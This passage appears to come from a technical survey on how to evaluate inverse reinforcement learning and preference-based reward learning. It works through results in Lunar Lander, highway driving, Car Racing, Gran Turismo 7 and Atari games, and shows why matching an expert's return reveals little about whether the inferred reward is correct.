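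QVIRL sets the value after an episode ends to zero. This convention is consistent, but QVIRL must still infer how bad a crash is. Because a skilled expert rarely crashes, the method has to rely on the prior and on how the expert avoids crashing.

In Lunar Lander, the prior on the reward has a mean of −1 for every step and a standard deviation of 50. If the inferred rewards stayed near −1 in parts of the sky that the expert never visits, an agent there would lose about 80 points by crashing after 80 steps and about 250 by flying for 250, so the rewards would favour crashing early. A cautious researcher wouldn't trust the mean rewards there, because the standard deviation is so large. But the apprentice's return might not reveal the problem, since an apprentice that flies like the expert seldom visits those parts of the sky.

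### Scoring a reward by the landings it ranks

Instead of scoring the apprentice, a researcher can ask a person to compare pairs of flights and check whether a reward ranks them the same way. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures this agreement. It is

$$\mathrm{TAC}=\frac{A-D}{\sqrt{(A+D+T_r)(A+D+T_h)}},$$

where $A$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and $D$ here is the number on which they disagree. $T_r$ counts pairs that only the reward scores as equal, and $T_h$ counts pairs that only the person does. With ten pairs, eight agreements and two disagreements, TAC is (8 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6. If the reward scores one of the two disputed pairs as equal, TAC rises to 7 ÷ √(10 × 9), or about 0.74. A value of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

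Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people write rewards. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips from the continuous version of Lunar Lander, in which the engines can fire at different strengths, and chose the better flight in each pair. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners then tried to set the eight reward weights to match these preferences. They all saw 15 of the pairs and the return their weights gave each flight. Six also saw the TAC each time they changed the weights.

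The experimenters trained new agents on each participant's final reward and recorded 125 flights. A flight counted as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad. The average success rate was 0.63 for participants who saw TAC and 0.20 for those who didn't (p = 0.0416). Participants who saw TAC also reported about 30% lower workload.

Success rates varied widely within each group. Without TAC, one participant's reward led to success in 99.2% of flights, and the other four participants' rewards never did. With TAC, the six success rates were 100%, 100%, 99.2%, 60%, 16.8% and 0%. The p-value is for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures would give about 0.083. If one more participant without TAC had reached 100%, the one-sided value would have been about 0.2. TAC may well help, but eleven participants are too few to establish that.

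The individual rewards are more informative about TAC itself.

| Reward | TAC | Landing success |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in reward | 0.62 | 100% |
| Participant with TAC, dense reward | 0.62 | 100% |
| Participant without TAC, high success | 0.64 | 99.2% |
| Participant without TAC, no success | 0.68 | 0% |
| Participant with TAC, landing bonus only | 0.73 | 16.8% |
| Participant with TAC, highest score | 0.81 | 99.2% |

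The participant with a TAC of 0.73 set seven weights to zero and gave 1,000 points for a safe landing. This reward agrees fairly well with the preferences, but it gives an agent that has never landed no guidance on how to start. The low success rate may therefore reflect how hard the reward is to learn from more than whether it is right.

The reward with a TAC of 0.68 probably failed for another reason. It gave 10 points for landing, −10 for crashing and −0.1 for each step with an engine on. An agent that landed after using the main engine and a side engine for 100 steps each would lose 20 points for engine use, so it would get −10 from these parts of the reward. An agent that fell and crashed without firing an engine would also get −10. TAC doesn't reveal this problem because it depends only on which of two flights scores higher, not by how much. It also covers only the flights in the sample,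 while a new agent can find others.

### Similar scores from different weights

Tuning the weights by hand was slow, so Muslimani and colleagues also trained rewards to maximise Soft-TAC, a smoothed version of TAC. They later used it in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. In Lunar Lander, they ran it ten times on the 148 pairs, starting from different random weights each time. These rewards come from a person's preferences between flights, not from demonstrations, so they are not IRL results, but they show how closely two rewards with different weights can agree on the same data.

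The table lists six of the eight weights for five of the ten rewards, along with the built-in reward. A negative speed weight rewards slowing down.

| TAC | Distance | Speed | Tilt | Leg contact | Crash | Safe landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | −6.34 | 0.16 | −18.02 | 4.81 | −32.92 | 99.29 |
| 0.86 | −4.58 | 0.84 | −9.00 | 4.19 | −25.38 | 37.63 |
| 0.85 | −6.03 | −1.81 | 0.08 | 3.95 | −15.42 | 22.79 |
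| 0.84 | −10.79 | −3.74 | −3.95 | −0.72 | −27.93 | 60.92 |
| 0.82 | −3.64 | −1.92 | −3.36 | 0.93 | −8.09 | 8.09 |
| 0.62 (built-in) | −100 | −100 | −100 | 10 | −100 | 100 |

All ten learned rewards favour getting closer to the pad and landing safely, and penalise crashes, but they differ on speed. The two highest-scoring rewards and the lowest-scoring one (TAC 0.81) give speeding up a positive weight, while the other seven (TAC 0.82 to 0.85) give it a negative weight. The speed weight of 0.16 is close to zero compared with the other weights in its row, but the weight of 0.84 is almost a fifth of the distance weight.

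Adding up the changes in speed explains this disagreement. Suppose a lander starts at a speed of 1 and comes to rest. Ignoring discounting, a weight of 0.84 lowers the flight's score by 0.84 points, and a weight of −1.92 raises it by 1.92. Each weight changes the score by the same amount for every landing that starts at that speed, so we can't infer the weight by comparing two such landings.

Comparing a landing with a crash reveals little more about the sign of the speed weight. If the craft hits the ground at a speed of 2, the weight of 0.84 gives the crash an advantage of 1.68 points, while the crash and landing weights in the same row give the landing an advantage of 63. The person's choices therefore hardly depend on whether the speed weight is positive or negative, and training can produce either.

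For the same reason, the wrong sign may do little harm to the best policy. It could still make learning harder, because an agent that has never landed gets a small reward for speeding up. Agents trained on the ten Soft-TAC rewards succeeded in 70% of flights on average, against 100% for the built-in reward. Agents trained on ten rewards from cross-entropy, the standard method for learning from preferences, succeeded in 50%, but the difference from Soft-TAC was not statistically significant. All ten cross-entropy rewards had a negative speed weight, so getting this sign right is not enough.

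The built-in reward has a lower TAC than any of the learned ones. If TAC covers all 148 pairs and there are no ties, a score of 0.62 means that the built-in reward misranks 28 pairs, while a score of 0.88 means nine. But the learned rewards, unlike the built-in one, were fitted to these preferences. Many of the pairs the built-in reward misranks may also involve flights that no good agent would make. For instance, when both flights failed, the person preferred a quick crash to a long hover followed by an inevitable crash. A reward can misrank such pairs and still have the right optimal policy.

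### What counts as a good landing

Bajgar and colleagues' expert learned from the built-in reward, so it makes sense to score the apprentice by that reward. Zhu and colleagues used a hand-written set of rules as their expert. They prefer the success rate because the rules weren't designed to maximise the built-in reward, so an apprentice that copies them can't be expected to earn a high return.

For example, if an expert keeps the main engine on for 100 steps longer than necessary, it loses 30 points on every flight, and so does a perfect copy. An apprentice that saves the fuel gets a higher return, although it acts less like the expert. The copy and the apprentice have the same success rate, so that measure is fairer to the copy, but it hides the difference in how they fly.

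The experiment tested behavioural cloning and did not infer a reward. A language model turned a written description of the expert's strategy into a small policy with 15 adjustable parameters, which were then fitted to the demonstrations. With ten demonstrations, ten such policies succeeded in 89.1% of flights on average, compared with 89.0% for the expert. But the standard deviation between policies was 18.4 percentage points, so some must have been much less reliable than the expert.

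It is also unclear which standard the apprentices should meet. The expert failed in about one flight in ten, but Zhu and colleagues kept only its successful flights as demonstrations. An apprentice that succeeds in 89% of its flights therefore does about as well as the expert, but worse than the demonstrations it learned from. For a method that matches feature expectations, training on these demonstrations would set the target at an expert that never fails.

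The success rates also depend on the definition of success. Muslimani and colleagues counted a flight as successful only if the lander touched the pad. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC rewards also landed safely off the pad in 14% of flights, so counting every safe landing would raise their success rate from 70% to 84%. The rate for agents trained on the cross-entropy rewards would stay at 50%.

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, set a different standard. They argue that people often aim for behaviour that is good enough, so a novice may be content with a slow or jerky landing as long as the craft doesn't crash. Their method tries to produce flights the demonstrator would accept, without inferring the demonstrator's limits.

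They compare flights on costs such as distance from the pad and speed of rotation. Suppose a demonstration has costs of 2 and 5 on these measures. An apprentice with costs of 1 and 4 is better on both, so the demonstrator should accept its flight however she weights them. An apprentice with costs of 0 and 6 lands more precisely but less smoothly, and whether she would accept that depends on her weights. As with Syed and Schapire's MWAL, the researcher has to know in advance whether higher or lower values of each feature are better, and the guarantee covers only the features included.

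The comparison also depends on how the flight starts. An apprentice that begins with a fast spin may be unable to land as smoothly as a demonstrator who began upright, even if it makes no mistakes. Shah and colleagues therefore compare each of the apprentice's flights only with demonstrations of the same task, and tasks can differ in their starting states. Zhu and colleagues instead average over 100 random starts. Their score estimates how often a policy will land from an ordinary start, but it doesn't show which starts cause the failures. A policy that fails only from the hardest tenth of starts, but always fails there, can get the same 90% as one that fails occasionally from any start.

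## Highway driving and racing

Driving involves more aims than landing, where success is easy to see. A driver has to balance going fast, keeping clear of other cars and staying in the right-hand lane, among other aims, and two competent drivers can balance them differently. Abbeel and Ng relied on this when they demonstrated five driving styles in their 2004 car simulator. An inferred reward therefore has to weigh the aims as the expert does, and a single score often can't show whether it does.

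### Equal scores from different driving

Suppose a driver can earn up to 1 point per second for 30 seconds. The reward for speed rises linearly from 0 at 20 metres per second to 0.8 at 30, and driving in the right-hand lane earns another 0.2. The left-hand lane is empty, but traffic in the right-hand lane moves at 27.5 metres per second. A driver who stays on the left at 30 metres per second scores 30 × 0.8 = 24, the same total as a driver who keeps pace with the traffic on the right, who scores 30 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 24.

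A researcher can't tell these drivers apart from the totals alone, so an apprentice could imitate the wrong one and still receive the maximum score. Reporting speed and lane use separately would reveal the error.

Other mistakes stay hidden even then. Suppose the expert is the driver on the right, and a method infers weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.4 for the lane, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The table gives the totals under both rewards, first in the original traffic and then after the right-hand lane has slowed.

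| Speed of right-hand lane | Driver's lane | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5 m/s | Left | 24 | 18 |
| 27.5 m/s | Right | 24 | 25.5 |
| 25 m/s | Left | 24 | 18 |
| 25 m/s | Right | 18 | 21 |

In the original traffic, the apprentice does exactly what the expert does. In the slower traffic, the expert would move left, but the apprentice stays behind the other cars and loses a quarter of the points. The researcher has to test the apprentice in traffic that the demonstrations didn't include to find the error.

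### Lawful and outlaw drivers

In an early experiment from 2010, Levine and colleagues used a simulated highway with two experts. The lawful one drove fast but not in the right-hand lane, and the outlaw drove fast except near police cars. Their average speeds were almost the same, 2.410 and 2.375 on the simulator's scale, so average speed alone is a poor measure of driving style.

They compared their own method, FIRL, which selects and combines the relevant features from a long list, with several others. One was a version of an older method, MMPBoost, that they started from a single feature, whether the car was driving at speed 1. They chose this feature because the other methods wrongly slowed down to that speed. The results for the lawful driver were:

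| Driver | Mispredicted actions | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost with speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

MMPBoost matches the expert's average speed exactly, which FIRL does not. But Levine and colleagues saw its lawful apprentice sometimes speeding in the right-hand lane and its outlaw apprentice often speeding past police cars, so it had not learned where to drive fast. The two methods also differ little in mispredicted actions, whereas the feature distance is three and a half times as large for MMPBoost as for FIRL.

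The videos show all the drivers on a stretch of highway that Levine and colleagues hadn't used for training, so an apprentice couldn't do well just by memorising the road. This is still a mild test of the reward, since the car and the kinds of situation stay the same. The researchers themselves judged that FIRL captured the two styles, although anyone can check this against the videos.

### Highway Env

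Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on Highway Env, a more recent simulator in which a car drives along a multi-lane road among other vehicles. The agent receives a 5 by 5 table of numbers rather than images, giving its own position and velocity and those of the four nearest vehicles. It can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

A drive lasts at most 30 seconds. The agent earns points for speed and for keeping to the right-most lane, and loses points for hitting another vehicle or leaving the road. The maximum score is 30. The expert was an agent that was trained on this reward and then chose its actions using the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=5$.

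As in Lunar Lander, QVIRL had the highest return and held-out likelihood when there were few demonstrations. But once there were three, every method, including behavioural cloning, drove about as well as the expert.

Three demonstrations are at most 90 seconds of driving. If that is enough for a method that only copies actions, the expert's behaviour must be fairly simple, at least in the situations that affect the score. Perhaps the expert mostly keeps going and changes lane when a car ahead is too close. A test this easy can show that a method works and needs little data, but, as with Lunar Lander, an expert-level return is almost no evidence about the inferred reward.

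As in the two-lane example, an apprentice that matches the expert's average return might still drive a little faster than the expert and keep right a little less, although a high held-out likelihood makes this less plausible.

The prior could also keep the inferred rewards too low without harming the apprentice's driving, as in Lunar Lander. Here the prior for each step's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the car makes one decision per second, a perfect drive earns 1 point per step, which is two standard deviations above the mean.

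### Car Racing

Car Racing shows a car on a winding track from above, with a new track in every episode. The agent controls the steering, accelerator and brake. The track consists of tiles that each span its full width, and a tile counts as visited when at least one wheel touches it. In the version that Zhu and colleagues describe, the score is

$$1000N-0.1T,$$

where $N$ is the share of tiles visited within 1,000 steps and $T$ is the number of steps the car takes to finish, or 1,000 if it runs out of time. Missing 1% of the tiles therefore costs as much as driving for 100 extra steps.

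Car Racing is hard partly because the apprentice must learn to interpret images, which is a separate problem from inferring the expert's preferences. *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (2020) describes an experiment with 20 demonstrations from a trained expert. Each agent received the last four images together, because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a widely used method, tended to fail because the apprentice had to learn to interpret the images from the discriminator's noisy output. With a behavioural cloning term added to the training objective, the apprentice drove nearly as well as the expert. Starting with behavioural cloning and then switching to GAIL worked less well, because the noisy reward spoiled what the agent had already learned. A low score in Car Racing may therefore mean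 only that the apprentice hasn't learned to interpret the images.

Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their apprentices the coordinates of the visible tiles instead of images. One of the researchers drove 200 episodes with a game controller and never left the track. The average score was 913.5, which corresponds to about 865 steps if every tile was visited. The team then used behavioural cloning to train two kinds of apprentice, a general neural network and a small policy that a language model had written from the researcher's description of how to drive. With ten demonstrations, the small policy averaged 921.6, slightly above the researcher's own average.

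Apprentices usually missed tiles by cutting a corner, and occasionally by spinning off the track. A car must have all four wheels off the track to miss a tile, and the demonstrator never did this. Cutting corners didn't necessarily save time. In one comparison over two corners, the neural network cornered more tightly, but the small policy was faster despite taking a longer route closer to the middle of the track.

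The score doesn't distinguish between cutting corners and driving slowly. A car that misses 2% of the tiles but finishes in 800 steps gets 980 − 80 = 900. A car that visits every tile in 1,000 steps also gets 900, although its cautious driving is much more like the demonstrator's. Zhu and colleagues therefore let each car drive for another 2,000 steps and separately recorded how much of the track it eventually covered. One weaker version of the small policy scored 824 but eventually covered 99.9% of the tiles. It had probably driven slowly rather than cut corners, although it could also have picked up some missed tiles on a second lap.

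An IRL apprentice might cut corners because the inferred reward gives too much weight to time, or because the reward is right but the steering is imprecise. The score can't distinguish between these explanations. In this experiment nobody inferred a reward, so the fault must lie in the copying. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) explains how such faults grow. Behavioural cloning learns from the states that the expert visits, but the apprentice's own small errors take it to other states. There it has no example to copy (a demonstrator who never leaves the track doesn't show how to get back onto it), so it makes larger errors and eventually can't recover.

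### Good driving under a reward fixed in advance

An agent can learn through practice to recover when it strays from the expert's behaviour, but it needs a reward to do so. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses one that requires no inference. It fills the agent's memory with the expert's transitions (a state, an action and the next state) and gives each a reward of 1. As the agent practises, it adds its own transitions with a reward of 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent on both sets of transitions.

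This gives the agent a reason to return to situations the expert has shown. With a discount factor of 0.99, following the demonstrations forever would be worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. Being 20 steps away would be worth about 82, and 40 steps away about 67. The real values are lower, because the agent gets a reward of 0 when it makes the same moves itself, but returning sooner is still better.

Reddy and colleagues tested SQIL in Car Racing with starting conditions that differed from those in the demonstrations, and it drove much better than behavioural cloning. One would expect this because if the car starts at an angle to the road, for example, behavioural cloning has no similar state to copy from, while the SQIL agent can try different moves and learn which lead back to states like those in the demonstrations.

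The result is encouraging for imitation, but it weakens the case for using return as evidence about preferences. SQIL's reward is the same whether the expert wants to go fast, stay in the middle of the track or save the tyres. A pointless swerve by the expert gets a reward of 1, as does a turn that prevents a crash. If an agent can drive well with this reward, driving well doesn't show that a method has inferred what the expert wants. Changing the starting conditions makes the test harder but doesn't solve this problem, because SQIL does well there too.

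A reward for acting like the expert contains the expert's preferences indirectly, in the sense that the expert's actions depend on them. But in the two-lane example, every demonstration shows a car in the right-hand lane and SQIL would reward all of them equally, so its reward doesn't indicate how slow the traffic must be before the expert would change lanes.

### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

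A more direct test of preferences is to ask for different driving styles and check whether the resulting drivers differ as requested. Muslimani and colleagues did this in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, using Soft-TAC, their method for learning a reward from preferences. As in Lunar Lander, this isn't IRL, but the same kind of test would work for a reward inferred from demonstrations.

The researchers wanted three driving styles: fast, aggressive and timid. For the fast style, they took 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers and ranked them automatically by lap time, which produced 1,429 pairs. For the other two, they recorded 79 races against 19 opponents. Experts watched the videos, without seeing any statistics, and ranked races with the same car from most aggressive to most timid, which produced 118 pairs. All the drives took place on the Circuit de la Sarthe, a long,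 fast track, in 19 of the game's 552 cars.

Muslimani and colleagues learned only the weight on progress along the track for the fast style, and only the weights on overtaking and collisions for the aggressive and timid styles. They kept all the other weights fixed and restricted the learned ones to between 0 and 15, so no reward could penalise overtaking or favour collisions. They then trained new agents on each reward and tested them in all 552 cars.

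| Reward | Progress weight | TAC | Lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | not reported | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | about 0.5 | 0.965 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | about 7 | 0.97 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

The Soft-TAC drivers were clearly the fastest, even though the two learned rewards had almost the same TAC, which measures how well a reward's ranking agrees with the preferences. Both rewards ranked nearly all of the recorded drives correctly, but the larger weight on progress made it matter more than the fixed parts of the reward when a new agent learned to drive.

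The weights differ because the two methods treat misranked pairs differently. Let $d$ be the return of the preferred drive minus the return of the other, so $d$ is negative when the reward ranks the pair wrongly. Soft-TAC maximises the average of $\tanh d$, and cross-entropy training maximises the average of $-\log(1+e^{-d})$. How hard a pair pulls on the weights depends on the slopes of these functions:

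$$1-\tanh^2 d\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+e^{d}}.$$

Soft-TAC's slope is about 0.0002 at both $d=-5$ and $d=5$, while cross-entropy's falls from 0.993 to 0.007. Other things being equal, one badly misranked pair therefore affects the cross-entropy gradient as much as 148 pairs ranked correctly by the same margin. According to Muslimani and colleagues, a few such pairs stopped the progress weight from growing under cross-entropy but had little effect under Soft-TAC.

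They present this as protection against mistaken labels, but the labels in this test came from lap times and so weren't mistaken. The misranked pairs must reflect something the reward couldn't express with a single adjustable weight. Ignoring these pairs happened to help because more weight on progress makes a driver faster. With only one weight to set, a researcher could also have found a good value by trying a few.

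The larger progress weight was also useful on a circuit other than Sarthe, though the gain over the default reward was small. Muslimani and colleagues trained new agents with the same rewards on Lago Maggiore, a more winding track, where the average lap took 135.9 seconds with Soft-TAC, 136.3 with the default reward and 137.4 with cross-entropy.

The measures for the aggressive and timid styles were overtaking attempts, collisions, the number of times the car left the track, and its finishing place. The agent always started last. In the table, 0 is first place and 19 is last.

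| Style and reward | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Times off track | Finishing place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, default | 4.02 | 9.28 | 3.65 | 16.01 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 3.60 | 18.98 | 3.94 | 16.62 |
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 4.03 | 24.05 | 7.90 | 16.63 |
| Timid, default | 2.72 | 4.40 | 2.48 | 16.98 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 2.06 | 2.47 | 2.75 | 17.47 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 18.19 |

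Soft-TAC's aggressive and timid drivers differ greatly on every measure except finishing place, where the gap is smaller but still statistically significant. Cross-entropy's drivers differ in the same directions, but by less. After correction for multiple tests, the two methods differ significantly from each other only in how often their aggressive drivers leave the track.

The aggressive drivers may have been careless rather than aggressive. They hit other cars more than twice as often as the default drivers but didn't try to overtake more often, and the learned rewards had reduced the penalty for collisions almost to zero. Muslimani and colleagues argue that crowding opponents and cutting corners are part of an aggressive style, and that spins and loss of grip cancelled out its advantage. Both explanations fit the data, because a collision counts as aggressive whether the driver was forcing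 a way past or not paying attention.

The researchers saved many versions of each agent during training and picked those that best fitted the style they wanted. This selection explains part of the gap between aggressive and timid drivers. Both styles use the same default reward, yet the "aggressive" drivers trained on it have twice as many collisions as the "timid" ones. The researchers selected agents this way for every reward, so the comparison between methods is fair. For Soft-TAC, the ratio is 24 to 1, far more than selection produced with the default reward, so the learned weights must account for much of the gap.

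The timid rewards also have puzzling negative TACs, between −0.24 and −0.27 with Soft-TAC and between −0.27 and −0.32 with cross-entropy, while the aggressive Soft-TAC rewards reach 0.77. Muslimani and colleagues don't explain the negative values. They may have scored the timid rewards against the aggressive ranking, in which case a negative TAC would be a good result. Otherwise, if there are no ties, a TAC of −0.27 means the reward ranks about 43 of the 118 pairs correctly. This could happen because the fixed parts of the reward favour fast races and the learned weight on overtaking can't go below zero. In that case, the agents would have learned to drive timidly from a reward that ranks most of the pairs differently from the experts.

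## Atari games

In Car Racing, an apprentice could fail simply because it hadn't learned to interpret the images. Atari video games, such as Pong and Space Invaders, pose the same problem on a larger scale. They have a built-in score, so researchers can easily check how well an apprentice plays. Finding out what an inferred reward responds to is harder, because many things on the screen change when a player does well.

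### From the screen to a score

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on two Atari games and describe the usual way to prepare the input. Software converts each frame to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, and the agent receives the last four images together, as in Car Racing. Each input therefore contains 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, compared with eight in Lunar Lander.

Researchers report the game's raw score, but they usually train agents on a clipped reward, which is +1 for any gain in score and −1 for any loss. Clipping changes nothing in Pong, where every point already counts as 1, but it can change the best strategy in a shooting game. Suppose a common alien is worth 10 points and a rare one 200, and a player can hit two common aliens in the time it takes to hit the rare one. Hitting the rare alien adds 200 to the raw score instead of 20, but earns a clipped reward of 1 instead of 2.

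An expert trained on clipped rewards would therefore ignore the rare alien. An apprentice that inferred this expert's reward perfectly would ignore it too, and would get a lower raw score than an apprentice that wrongly inferred that the expert valued it. In this case, the raw score measures skill at the game, but it isn't the expert's true reward.

A reward network trained on pixels could also use the visible score, or just its number of digits, to predict reward without learning anything about how to play. Covering the score removes the most obvious cue but leaves others.

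Adversarial IRL worked on simulated robots before it worked on Atari games. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, adapted it to images and found that it never did better than random play on Atari. One difficulty is that game images are much larger inputs than the 376 numbers used for even a simulated humanoid robot. Another is that rewards in games change abruptly. For example, a shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. A third is that experts solve the same problem in different ways. If an expert sometimes dodges an obstacle to the left and sometimes to the right, a method that rewards both directions equally may produce an apprentice that wavers and hits it.

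Tucker and colleagues also found that the discriminator memorised the demonstrations. When they gave it new games by the same expert, it classified more than half of the play as the apprentice's. They reduced the problem by training the discriminator on more of the apprentice's past play and by compressing each screen into a short list of numbers. The ball in Pong covers so few pixels that ordinary compression nearly erased it, so they designed a version that sorts pixels into a few kinds of object.

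With eight expert games, the improved method came close to the expert in Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, it scored some points, while the expert scored over 400. The apprentice accelerated and stayed on the road but ran into other cars. Tucker and colleagues took this as a sign that the approach can learn appropriate rewards. But the low score doesn't show how good the final reward was, because adversarial training keeps changing the reward while the apprentice learns from it.

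### IQ-Learn

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoided the contest between two networks by training only one. It outputs a soft Q-value for each action, which counts later rewards plus a bonus for keeping behaviour varied. This is the entropy-seeking expert from the corridor example, with $\lambda=1$. The value of a state and the probability of each action follow directly:

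$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

In the Atari tests the method works as follows:

1. The agent plays the game, choosing actions with the probabilities above, and stores what happens.
2. The algorithm draws half of a batch of moves from the demonstrations and half from the agent's own play.
3. It adjusts the network to increase
$$\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[x-\tfrac{1}{4\alpha}x^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[V(s_0)\big],\qquad x=Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s').$$
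4. After many repetitions, the researcher can compute the reward for any move as $x$, that is, $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$.

The first part of the objective raises the implied reward $x$ on the expert's moves. Its squared term stops $x$ from growing without limit, with a strength that depends on $\alpha$. The second part lowers the value of the starting states $s_0$, which prevents the network from assigning high values to everything. The algorithm estimates this second part from the moves in the batch.

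Suppose the expert's move has a Q-value of 2.5 and leads to a screen where the two available actions have Q-values of 2 and 1. The value of that screen is $\log(e^2+e^1)\approx2.31$, and the agent takes the better action there 73% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for the expert's move is 2.5 − 0.99 × 2.31 ≈ 0.21.

When the algorithm estimates both parts from the expert's own games, the objective simplifies to

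$$\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]-\tfrac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\big[x^2\big].$$

The first term is the objective of behavioural cloning, and the second favours small rewards. Adding a constant to all the Q-values in one state doesn't affect the first term, but it changes the reward by potential shaping, so the algorithm picks the shaped version with the smallest squared rewards. In the corridor, a preference for small rewards led to the shaped reward instead of the true one.

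Garg and colleagues gave IQ-Learn 20 games by a trained expert in each of six Atari games.

| Game | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| Beam Rider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
| Q*bert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

The apprentice did about as well as the expert in Space Invaders, Seaquest and Q*bert, and clearly worse only in Beam Rider. It needed about 300,000 steps of play. GAIL, the adversarial method from the Car Racing tests, still performed at a close to random level after a million steps.

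These scores come from an agent acting on the Q-values, so they don't test the reward computed from those Q-values. To test that reward, Garg and colleagues calculated its correlation with the game's own reward. In Pong the correlation was 0.67, so a straight-line fit would explain about 45% of the variation. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it was 0.99.

A reward can correlate highly with the game score without capturing the expert's aims. Games that resemble the expert's usually have high scores, so a reward that measured only resemblance would also correlate with the score. On Hopper, SQIL had a correlation of 0.72, although it sets its rewards in advance. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes them hard to reuse in other environments.

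### Twenty demonstrations of Pong and Space Invaders

Bajgar and colleagues repeated this test on two of the games, with their own expert, to find out whether QVIRL could work from pixels. Each method learned from 20 games, and they tested its predictions of the expert's actions on five more.

| Method | Pong, return | Pong, log-likelihood | Space Invaders, return | Space Invaders, log-likelihood |
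|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so a return of 20 means winning by about 21 to 1. Behavioural cloning, which infers no reward, wins by almost as much, and the differences between the scores of behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn and QVIRL are within the margin of error. As with Lunar Lander and highway driving, a near-perfect score in Pong is no evidence that a method has inferred what the expert wants.

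The methods differ more clearly in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn beat behavioural cloning by 143 points, about two and a half standard errors. QVIRL beat behavioural cloning by 104 points, only about 1.6 standard errors, and trailed IQ-Learn by less than one standard error. The result supports Bajgar and colleagues' modest claim that QVIRL can handle pixels without playing noticeably worse than IQ-Learn.

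Bajgar and colleagues computed the likelihoods differently for QVIRL than for the other methods, so QVIRL's apparently large advantage may come partly from the calculation. For QVIRL they used a formula that makes predictions less confident when the Q-values are uncertain. For the other methods they used a single set of Q-values or, for behavioural cloning, the network's direct output. Suppose the mean Q-values of two actions differ by 10, $\beta=1$, and the expert takes the worse one. The ordinary Boltzmann formula gives this choice a log-likelihood of −10, while QVIRL's formula gives −1.9 if the difference has a standard deviation of 10.

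QVIRL's lower confidence has some value, but it could account for the method's entire advantage. A fairer comparison would also score QVIRL using only its mean Q-values, or adjust the other methods' confidence using separate demonstrations.

If the figures are averages per action, as in the earlier tests, all four methods did worse than guessing uniformly at random. Both games normally offer six actions, and assigning each a probability of 1/6 would give a log-likelihood of −1.79. An apprentice can still win at Pong with such predictions because some actions are equivalent. For example, moving the paddle has the same effect with or without the fire button pressed. As in Lunar Lander, confidently predicting the wrong one of two equivalent actions greatly lowers the likelihood but doesn't affect the game.

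The opposite happens in Pong, where AVRIL predicts better than behavioural cloning but earns a much lower return. The return's standard error of 9.7 points suggests that AVRIL played well in some runs and lost badly in others.

QVIRL also relied on a prior that the researchers designed for each game. Under this prior, screens with similar patches and movement are likely to have similar rewards, and the researchers set by hand how much each kind of similarity counts. Assuming that similar screens have similar rewards is a sensible way to learn from 20 games, but it fits poorly with the abrupt rewards that Tucker and colleagues describe, where one pixel separates a hit from a miss.

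### Outscoring the demonstrator

An apprentice that only copies a weak player will also play weakly. If an apprentice scores far more than anyone it learned from, its reward must have led it to play in ways the demonstrations didn't show. A high score is therefore better evidence about the reward when the demonstrators are weak than when the expert plays almost perfectly.

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested this with a method called T-REX. They recorded 12 games from an agent at successive stages of its training, when it still played badly, and ranked them by their true scores. T-REX learns a reward for each screen so that better games get higher totals. If $\hat R_i$ and $\hat R_j$ are the total inferred rewards of two games, the model's probability that game $j$ is the better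 one is

$$\frac{e^{\hat R_j}}{e^{\hat R_i}+e^{\hat R_j}}.$$

A reward of zero everywhere can explain any set of demonstrations, but it can't explain a ranking, because it gives each demonstration in a pair a 50% chance of being the better one. The 12 demonstrations make only 66 pairs, so for most games the researchers cut them into short clips and formed 6,000 pairs of clips. They covered the score, the number of lives, and other displays, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest. They then froze the reward and trained a new agent on it for 50 million frames.

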